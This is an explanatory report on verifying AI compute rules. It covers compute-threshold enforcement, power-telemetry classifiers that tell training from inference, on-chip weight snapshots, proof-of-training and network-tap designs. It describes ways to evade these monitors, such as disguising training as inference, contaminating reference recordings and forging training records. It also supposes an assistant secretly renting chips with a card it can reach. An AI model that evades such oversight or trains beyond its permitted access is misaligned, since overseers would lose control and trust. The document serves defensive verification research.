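*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem for the European Union. It is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not state the Commission's position. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. A company might avoid those duties by understating a training run's compute or not declaring the run.

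To catch understatement, Erben and colleagues would compare two estimates of a run's compute, one based on the hardware and its running time and the other on the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so only a gap of more than about tenfold would count as evidence of a breach. The regulator could also ask cloud providers for their own records, although this is less useful when the provider and the AI developer belong to the same company.

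For undeclared runs, they propose two main approaches. Cloud providers would have to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators would also keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, compulsory disclosure, chip sales and, if necessary, satellite images and energy data. The EU's jurisdiction limits both approaches, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

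The study also suggests inferring from a model's test scores how much computation it probably needed. This could show that a laboratory had understated the computation used for a released model, but it would not detect an unreleased one.

These methods are aimed at much larger clusters than the example laboratory's. A 2023 U.S. executive order, which Erben and colleagues cite as a precedent, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, 100 times the capacity of the laboratory's 1,000 chips. Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. According to *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a forum post about a paper on enforcing a pause in AI development, nobody could rule out hidden facilities with full confidence, even ones with 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

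Tracking the chips themselves may be more promising. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that report their own location, so that owners could show they still have them, and chips that report how much computation they have done. Both kinds would need protection against physical tampering by skilled attackers, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. Random sampling is also more likely to detect the diversion of thousands of chips than the loss of eight.

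Renting chips is the easier route for a small violation. At $2 per chip-hour, the price in one of Baker and colleagues' estimates, the fine-tuning job above would cost $58. An employee could pay for it with a personal card, and so could an assistant with access to one. Customer checks aimed at frontier training would not detect the job.

The auditor can look for rented chips in the laboratory's invoices and expense claims, and ask the main cloud providers which accounts the laboratory holds. Because such a job costs so little, prevention is more realistic than detection. The laboratory could keep payment details and cloud credentials from the assistant, and use the firewall to block its access to companies that rent chips. Copying a 70-billion-weight model to an outside machine would also require sending about 140 GB through that firewall, although the assistant could avoid this by training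 a model already available for download.

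## Telling training from inference by power draw: the telemetry experiments

Labeling a training job as inference doesn't change the total chip-hours in a laboratory's ledger, so the auditor needs an independent way to check the labels. Power draw is a poor measure of how many operations a chip has performed, but it better indicates what kind of work the chip is doing.

### How training shows up in the measurements

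*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model computes its output. In the backward pass, the program works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and in the optimizer update it changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it.

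The optimizer update is the easiest phase of training to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it more than arithmetic does, so the chip's power dips briefly before the next forward pass. In large training runs, the power of the whole cluster also rises and falls more slowly, about once a second, because the chips compute together and then exchange results before any of them can continue. An inference server's power has no such regular cycle, because the server constantly adds and removes users' requests.

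| Measurement | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A regular cycle, with a dip at each update | Irregular, following the requests |
| Memory | Weights, plus the error calculations and the optimizer's records | Weights, plus the text in progress |
| Network | Large synchronised exchanges at every step | Little traffic between separate copies of the model |
| Storage | Large files (checkpoints) saved at regular intervals | Weights read at the start, little written |

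Training every weight with Adam, a common optimizer, takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 2 for inference. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 1.1 TB against 140 GB. Training a small adapter takes far less memory than training every weight, because the program stores gradients and optimizer state only for the adapter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using the difference in network traffic to prevent large training runs, not just detect them. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the exchanges that a larger training run needs. This would stop a run across all 1,000 of the example laboratory's chips, but not a fine-tuning job on eight chips, which would fit inside one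 group.

### Experiments on real chips

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and used up to eight chips at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 were work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a classifier (a program that sorts new recordings by their resemblance to labelled examples) and found that it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training.

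They then spent five rounds designing disguises for training and refitting the classifier. When they tested it on families of disguise missing from its examples, it averaged 92.2%, but it detected less than 90% of the runs in five of the 20 families and only about 43% in the hardest. The measurements reach the auditor through software that the laboratory controls, so they count as evidence against a dishonest laboratory only if the hardware prevents tampering.

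Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

The researchers recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. After they added disguised examples to the classifier's training set, it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even when the examples left out the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise mixed small adapter updates into long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught between 48% and 88% of that training. A separate rule that detected the update's dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%,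 which would be a serious burden for a company training a frontier model but would matter much less to someone fine-tuning an adapter.

A checker can also learn from just one kind of work. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a checker fitted only to power traces from training Llama language models on a single chip. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama reference. Inference was further away, and so was the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

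The Qwen result suggests that an auditor could recognise language-model training without having seen the model before. But the checker did not recognise the ResNet-50 run as training, so an auditor who used it would need a reference for each type of model the assistant might train.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a checker only to recordings of declared inference and idling. The checker looks for anything that differs from those recordings, so it needs no examples of training. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current measurements from an H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The checker flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference,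 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This method suits a frozen assistant, whose permitted work is unusually narrow, but it depends on accurate reference recordings of that work. If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, false alarms will usually expose the mistake. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A reference contaminated with undeclared work is more dangerous. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training but showed no sign of the failure on declared work.

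Inspectors therefore have to watch the reference recordings being made over several days, because a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also run their own training jobs occasionally to check that the monitor reacts. These test jobs have to resemble the permitted work about as closely as a hidden job would, since even the contaminated monitor flagged ordinary training.

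Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The one fitted to disguised examples flagged as training every window in which the model was reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. The one fitted without disguised examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. These errors occurred even though both studies used an H200 and the same type of probe, so an auditor can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold in another laboratory.

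### From one chip to a building

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, and an auditor might get only a meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated such a meter and looked for the once-a-second cycle of a large training run. The cycle drifts because a hot chip or a congested link slows every step, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a drifting signal.

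The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total jumps in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Random fluctuations can stand out in any one frame, but a path that connects them has to jump around, which lowers its score. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

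Of eight ways to hide the cycle, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often defeated the method. At its strongest, this variation hid the cycle in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, this kind of variation also nearly doubled, or more than doubled, the computation needed to reach the same result.

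These figures apply to a training run that dominates the building's power draw. The simulated data centre always contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs as background, each using 1.25% of the peak power, and the method was designed to ignore them. An eight-chip job in the example laboratory would use about 0.8% of the chips. To detect it, the auditor would need meters much closer to the chips, perhaps one for each server.

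| Study | Hardware | Distance from a real data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | Relies on the chips' own readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Five-second traces, one job at a time |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | One chip | Controlled setting with a few types of model |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One small model, and disguises that did not adapt to the checker |
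| Kimpson and colleagues | None | Simulated power throughout |

Recordings from working clusters would help, but their owners may not want to publish them. *TRACE artifact*, the code from a study of what auditors can learn about large training runs from telemetry, covers two real cases without releasing the raw measurements. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying work by power draw would be "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could label their examples correctly. The 2026 experiments are encouraging for a company audit, but they don't overturn that judgement about states because none of them included an opponent with a state's time and engineers.

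### When the label is right but the conclusion is wrong

Even a perfect classifier would not settle the launch claim, because some training consists largely or entirely of forward passes.

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve language models, alternates between generating answers and training on them. Generating the answers is physically the same as inference. By the operation counts above, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the program trains once on every token it generates.

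Generation takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the computation, because generating text one token at a time uses a chip inefficiently. Suppose the chips reach 10% of their rated speed when generating and 40% when training. The 2 units of computation for generation then take 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 units of time, and the 6 for training take 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15, so generation fills 57% of the run. If the program also discards half of its answers before training, the share rises to 73%. A laboratory may put the two kinds of work on separate chips, and a classifier would then correctly label most of the run's chip-hours as inference.

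Evolution strategies, an older family of training methods, need no backward pass. The program makes small random changes to the weights, runs each altered model on the task and compares the scores. If one change lowers the error from 2.30 to 2.28 and the opposite change raises it to 2.33, the program moves the weights slightly in the direction that helped, then repeats the process many times. This usually takes far more forward passes than ordinary training takes steps, so it is a poor way to build a large model from scratch. Researchers have, however, used it to fine-tune existing models. The training samples that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded all used backward passes, so their detection rates don't apply to evolution strategies.

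A workload labeled "inference" may therefore still change the weights, and detecting this requires checking the weights themselves. Ordinary inference can load its weights once and keep them for the whole month, whereas both of these methods have to put changed weights on the chips repeatedly. An attested service like Tinfoil's would expose new weights loaded from disk, and monitoring the weights in memory could catch changes made after loading.

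A "training" label can also mislead because the rule allows people to start training jobs. Okafor submitted job 4107 from her desk, so a classifier that flagged it as training would be correct but would not have found a violation, and the power trace doesn't show that a person launched the job. Kimpson also recorded training runs in which the program calculated every update and then discarded it. The monitor flagged every window, although the weights never changed.

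### A hundred false alarms

A classifier only has to pick out jobs for closer examination, not deliver a verdict. Kimpson proposes treating an alarm like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation. The auditor could first compare the alarms with the job log and set aside every declared training job with a valid human signature. That would leave jobs that the laboratory declared as inference but that look like something else.

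The number of alarms determines whether this is practical. Suppose the laboratory declares 10,000 inference jobs in the month, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones and catches 95% of the hidden training jobs.

| Hidden training jobs | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
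| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

At half an hour each, 100 false alarms would take 50 hours to examine, which one auditor could manage in a month. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce 306 false alarms among 10,000 jobs, which would take 153 hours. In their experiments, 97.4% of the runs that the classifier labelled as training were training, but training runs made up more than half of the sample. If only ten of the 10,000 jobs were hidden training jobs, only about 3% of the classifier's alarms would be correct.

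The calculation also assumes one test per job, whereas a monitor tests the same job repeatedly. A ten-hour job contains 120 five-minute windows. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 720,000 chip-hours would produce about 82,000 false alarms. Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor raised no alarms during declared text generation, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour.

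The auditor should therefore combine the evidence from all of a job's windows and set one error rate for the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over a day-long run. If that rate held for the laboratory's jobs, 10,000 of them would produce about ten false alarms. A different kind of check, such as reading the job's stored script or looking for newly saved weights, could remove most of those. An AI inspector could read the scripts first, but the auditor would have to measure its error rate too.

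The laboratory and the auditor also need to agree beforehand on what happens after an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a technical mismatch does not show whether cheating or a fault caused it. The agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as a violation, but a laboratory that can explain away any alarm as a malfunction has less reason to fear being caught cheating.

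The classifier can also miss training jobs, which the auditor then never examines. Suppose the auditor starts the month estimating a 10% chance of one hidden training job, examines every alarm, and finds nothing wrong. Suppose too that the examination always recognises a real training job. If the classifier catches 95% of such jobs, the chance that one was hidden falls to about 0.6%. If it catches only 48%, the low end of Gargiulo and Kulp's range for disguised adapter training, the chance falls only to about 5.5%.

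## Inspecting chips for stored weight snapshots: Shavit's proposal

A power meter can indicate that a chip is training, but not which weights are in its memory. Modelwrap checks the weights as they are read from disk, then relies on the hardware and software not to change them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed recording the weights in the chip's memory. He wanted to catch large training runs that break a rule, even if a government owns the chips.

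A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so software divides the weights into pieces called shards and gives each chip one. Training changes every shard at every step, which makes a shard a kind of fingerprint of the run up to that moment. The scheme uses these fingerprints as follows:

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
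2. The firmware hashes the shard in memory and sends a copy of the shard to the owner's storage.
3. It keeps the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.
4. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering.
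5. For each hash, the owner must produce the original shard and a training record that explains how those weights came about.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could have harmless weights in memory each time. The owner can't make up a shard afterwards, because it wouldn't match the hash.

### How many chips to inspect

Visiting every chip would be expensive, so Shavit calculated how many the inspectors need to sample:

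s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | The result |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 30 |
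| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips that the owner has | 1,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

These values describe a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a cluster as large as the example laboratory's. The run needs about 3,630 chip-days, which is equivalent to using 121 chips, or 12.1% of the cluster, for 30 days. A chip that takes 0.1 snapshots a day has a 95% chance of taking at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has an 11.5% chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspecting 19 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some.

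Shavit's table gives the number of inspections per year. Two of its rows are:

| Training run | FLOP | Published, 1,000 chips | Published, 100,000 chips | Exact formula, 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 229 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 118 |

The published numbers are slightly too high, and so on the safe side, because they match the approximation ln(1 − x) ≈ −x, which is less accurate when the run takes up much of the cluster.

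Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner avoid detection, because the inspectors return every month. Shavit found that making a run 100 times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the probability.

### Snapshots of a frozen model

An auditor checking chips reserved for a frozen assistant can skip the hardest step in Shavit's scheme, which is proving that a training record is genuine.

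Suppose the example laboratory's assistant has 70 billion weights and each copy runs on eight chips, each holding a 17.5 GB shard of the weights. On day 1 the laboratory registers a hash of each shard and the root hash of the whole model. The hash of every later snapshot from a reserved chip must match the registered hash for that chip's shard. The auditor only has to compare two short strings, and the laboratory doesn't have to explain how the weights were produced.

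In a footnote, Shavit calls inference "particularly straightforward" and suggests verifying its snapshots in much the same way as those from training. A freeze makes this even easier because the auditor knows in advance which weights the snapshots should match.

A freeze also makes each snapshot stronger evidence of a violation. Under a rule that limits the size of training runs, a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner might have stopped before the limit. Shavit's formula therefore only guarantees detection of runs at least twice as large as H. Under a freeze, a single snapshot of the wrong weights on the assistant's chips is enough to start an investigation.

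The comparison has to be exact, and inference software may rearrange or compress the weights as it loads them, so the laboratory has to register the weights as they appear in memory. If the laboratory later runs the assistant on four chips per copy instead of eight, it needs to register four new shard hashes. It also has to register any adapters.

Snapshots can expose training that a power classifier would misclassify as inference. For example, a snapshot taken during a training run using evolution strategies would probably fail to match.

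### The chance of catching a small job

The expected number of snapshots from a job is the snapshot rate times the chip-days it uses. Consider a one-hour job on 64 chips at Shavit's rate of 0.1 per chip per day:

expected snapshots = 0.1 × 64 × (1 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.27

probability of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.27) ≈ 23%

To raise this probability to 95%, each chip would have to take about 1.12 snapshots a day. The table gives the probabilities for other small violations.

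| Violation | Chip-hours | 0.1 snapshots a day | 1.12 snapshots a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces one copy of the assistant for 40 minutes | 5.3 | 2% | 22% |
| The fine-tuning job from the compute accounts | 29 | 11% | 74% |
| 64 chips for one hour | 64 | 23% | 95% |
| Eight chips for ten hours | 80 | 28% | 98% |

Only the chip-hours matter here, so cutting a job into small pieces doesn't make it harder to catch.

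These probabilities assume that the auditor reads every chip's log. If the auditor reads only 20 of the 1,000 logs, the chance of finding the one-hour job at the lower rate drops from 23% to about 0.5%. Sampling chips works for detecting a run that occupies a tenth of the cluster for a month. Enforcing a frozen-assistant rule requires all the logs, so the chips would have to send their signed hashes to the auditor's server.

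Inspectors would still need to examine some chips in person, because an owner with unlimited physical access might be able to make a chip sign false hashes. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. If the owner had tampered with 64 chips, an inspection of 20 would include at least one of them about 74% of the time. If the owner had tampered with only eight, the chance would fall to 15%, and inspectors would have to examine about 310 chips to raise it to 95%.

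### What the interruptions cost

In a large training run, a pause on one chip stops all the others, because they have to wait for its results.

*CRIUgpu* (2025), which describes a tool that saves a whole running job so that it can resume later, gives an upper limit for the length of a pause. Saving a training job with 54 GB in an H100's memory froze the job for about 50 seconds and took 77 seconds in total. This is an upper limit because the tool also copied the CPU's state and the test machine wrote to a slow hard disk. According to *LooseLeaf* (2026), a newer tool restores a GPU's memory at close to the full speed of the link between the chip and its host. At about 64 GB per second, which is typical for an H100, 54 GB would take less than a second.

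Hashing need not add much time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed models directly in GPU memory up to 269 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, report that hashing on the GPU cuts the time to sign a model from minutes to seconds.

The following table compares pauses of 50 seconds and 2 seconds, at 1.12 snapshots per chip per day.

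| Work | Pauses per day | Time lost at 50 seconds | Time lost at 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the assistant, on 8 chips | 9 | 7.5 minutes (0.5%) | 18 seconds (0.02%) |
| Okafor's training job, on 256 chips | 287 | 4 hours (17%) | 10 minutes (0.7%) |

Shavit thought that owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so large training jobs need the shorter pauses. He also considered having a trusted server trigger the snapshots, which could let all the chips in a job pause together. But the owner might notice the signal and swap the weights before the signal reached the chips.

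Snapshots can be far more frequent on the assistant's chips, because each pause stops only eight of them. A 95% chance of catching a 40-minute substitution would require about 13.5 snapshots per chip per day. With two-second pauses, each copy of the assistant would lose under four minutes a day. It could lose even less if the firmware copied out the weights only when the hash failed to match.

### Training records for the other chips

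People run permitted experiments elsewhere in the cluster, and a snapshot taken there will contain unregistered weights. The laboratory has to show which job produced those weights, using what Shavit calls a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, its training data in order, and checkpoints of its weights.

To check a transcript, an auditor could use proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for settling who had trained a model. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Small rounding differences between chips build up during training, so the result never matches exactly, and the auditor accepts any result within a set distance. The owner has to keep a copy of each shard because the auditor can't measure this distance from hashes.

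Later researchers used little compute to produce false records that passed the test, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts. The verifier can repeat only a small part of a run, so invented checkpoints elsewhere may go unnoticed. More than one record may also lead to the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that proof-of-learning assumes that making a second valid record is at least as hard as training the model. If that assumption is wrong, an owner could "prove" both that a model had trained on certain data and that it had not.

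Shavit's scheme needs something stronger than proof-of-learning, which was meant to stop an outsider from cheaply claiming someone else's model. An owner who breaks the rules has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on part of this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call it proof-of-training-data, and it requires the trainer to convince the verifier that a model's weights came from a particular set of data.

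Their main test works because a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. Suppose its error on unseen text is 3.10 and hardly changes during a training step. On the batch recorded as coming next, the error falls from 3.09 before the step to 2.95 after it. The drop suggests that the model trained on that batch. The test needs only a sample of the data and no retraining, so a verifier can apply it to every part of a run.

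Choi and colleagues also require the trainer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed that depends on the data. This makes it much harder to design data that steer training towards a chosen result. The tests caught all the attacks published by then and added as little as 1.3% to the computation. But the method is "not provably robust", it can miss a change to a few examples, and the verifier has to see the weights and data. Fine-tuning also starts from an existing model rather than random weights, so the record would have to begin with a checkpoint the laboratory had already declared.

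Checking the frozen-assistant rule requires less information from training records than verifying a treaty would. The auditor only needs to know whether the snapshot belongs to Okafor's job, not what data she used. Suppose a chip takes a snapshot at 02:10 on day 4, and the laboratory attributes it to job 4107. The auditor can take the last checkpoint before 02:10, run the code that Okafor signed and check whether the resulting weights are close to those in the snapshot. If no signed job produces such weights, the chip was doing work that the job log doesn't account for.

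The scheme supports the launch claim mainly by helping to expose jobs that bypass the scheduler, since these can still leave snapshots. But snapshots don't show who started a job. A coding agent launched job 4620 from Hansen's session, and the weights from that job would still match the log.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Laboratories are reluctant to show an auditor their weights and data. Shavit proposed running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The laboratory loads its files there, and the auditor learns only whether the checks passed. A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job mathematically, by convincing a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

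Such proofs can already cover small pieces of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the steps of adapter training were computed correctly on the stated data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets out a protocol for proving that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared procedure and a committed dataset. But the proofs are slow to produce. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

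*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving the finished model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what score the weights achieve on them. This took 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model, and the time doesn't depend on how long the training took. The method is a good way to check a claim about a secret model's abilities, but it doesn't help verify a freeze, because a retrained assistant could get an acceptable score too, and a hash identifies the registered weights with less computation.

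Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of a full training run are within reach. They put the overhead of their design during training at 2–10%, whereas Baker and colleagues had reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000-fold. The new design reduces overhead by using spot checks. The chips commit to hashes of their intermediate results as they train, and the auditor later picks a step and asks for proof of randomly chosen numbers within it. Checking 4,605 numbers is almost certain to catch an error that affects 1% of the numbers in that step. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the chips round every number the same way each time, so that the trainer can repeat a step exactly.

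So far this is only a plan. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass at a realistic scale, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, so it would leave out much of what the example laboratory's researchers do.

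Even a perfect proof would cover only runs the laboratory chose to declare. The auditor would still need snapshots, or some other record of what the chips did, to find undeclared runs.

### What the firmware has to get right

The proposal depends on chips running the logging firmware. Chips would have to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

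The chip also has to block a return to older signed firmware that lacks logging. Shavit suggests that chips report their firmware version through attestation well before an inspection, because an owner might otherwise install the logging version just beforehand. Signatures provide little assurance if the verifier suspects that the manufacturer is helping the owner, so Shavit recommends security hardware with a published design that both sides can examine.

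The firmware also has to find the weights. Different programs put them in different parts of memory, and hashing the whole memory wouldn't work because it also holds the text being processed, which changes constantly. Shavit first suggests that the chip log which regions the owner says hold the weights, and which program was running, so that inspectors can check the claim later. He also suggests a stricter alternative, in which the chip runs only programs that a trusted server has approved.

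A frozen assistant makes this easier because the auditor has only one inference program to examine. But finding the registered weights in the right place doesn't prove the chip was computing with them. A 17.5 GB shard leaves more than 60 GB free on an 80 GB chip, enough room for a second set of weights. The auditor therefore needs evidence of which program was running, and that program should have a fixed limit on what else it can keep in memory.

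Data centres also use AI chips for non-AI work such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no simple way for firmware to distinguish this from training. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt, in which case the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner had opened to monitoring. Power measurements have since become a promising way to distinguish the two kinds of work. The example laboratory could also avoid the problem by keeping its non-AI work on separate machines. The scheme does not cover undeclared chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

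### Could current chips do this?

Current chips have some of the features Shavit's scheme needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 has keys built in at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature when it starts and can produce attestation reports. But he classifies Shavit's scheme as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart add that the H100 appears to block a return to old firmware, though probably not securely enough for this purpose.

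Some treaty proposals already include verification methods that engineers have not fully developed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which four include on-chip verification and four include cryptographic proof of training.

Scher and Thiergart estimate, with low confidence, that on-chip weight logging is one to five years away, assuming very strong political will. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious device that could check a rule itself and report only whether the owner had complied. For a frozen assistant, it would compare each snapshot with the registered hashes and send the auditor a yes or no.

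Scher and Thiergart think weight logging is probably worth trying on existing chips in the meantime. If a chip can't attest to its own firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to a host processor that can, and letting the host manage the snapshots. The example laboratory could start with a program that hashes the assistant's weights in GPU memory at random times and sends the results to the auditor. The program would be the weak point, because someone could tamper with it. Spoczynski and Melara's framework can already hash quickly on the GPU, but hardware proof that nobody has tampered with the check requires a future generation of Intel's secure hardware.

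## Recording a cluster's traffic and re-running samples: the network-tap designs

Attestations, chip certificates and weight snapshots all come from the chips under inspection. A verifier who suspects that the prover has tampered with those chips needs evidence from outside them. Two related designs get this evidence by recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, then re-running a random sample of the recorded work.

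*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, sets out the full process. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) specifies the recording device in more detail. Both designs are meant for rival states, and both need guards, cameras and sensors to make sure the cluster has no other link to the outside.

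### One request from start to finish

Suppose the example laboratory uses a single cable to connect the assistant's servers to the researchers' computers, the scaffold and the job scheduler. On day 14 a researcher asks the assistant to compare the results of two experiments.

1. The request travels along the cable to the servers, and the answer comes back the same way. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, records both.
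2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of, say, 150 packets. It doesn't interpret the messages, so one group may contain the end of one answer and the start of the next.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two. The verifier stores one copy with its time of arrival. The laboratory uses the other to confirm that the tap sends out nothing except correct hashes.
4. The laboratory keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest, which lists the request behind each hash and how the servers processed it.
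5. On day 30 the verifier picks this hash at random. The laboratory has to load the 150 packets, the full request and the assistant's weights into a sealed facility in its own building.
6. Computers in the facility check the packets against the stored hash and the weights against the root hash from day 1. They then run the request again and compare the answers.
7. The laboratory, the verifier and a third party each have their own computer in the facility. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves on another split fibre. The request, the answer and the weights stay inside.

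The splitters matter because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope, as nobody can with a modern processor. According to the MIRI draft, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with all but extremely simple chips.

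The verifier's own computer may be too slow to run a large model, but it can pass the work to fast, untrusted chips as long as it gives them the request and withholds the laboratory's reported answer. Otherwise, tampered chips could return that answer without doing the computation.

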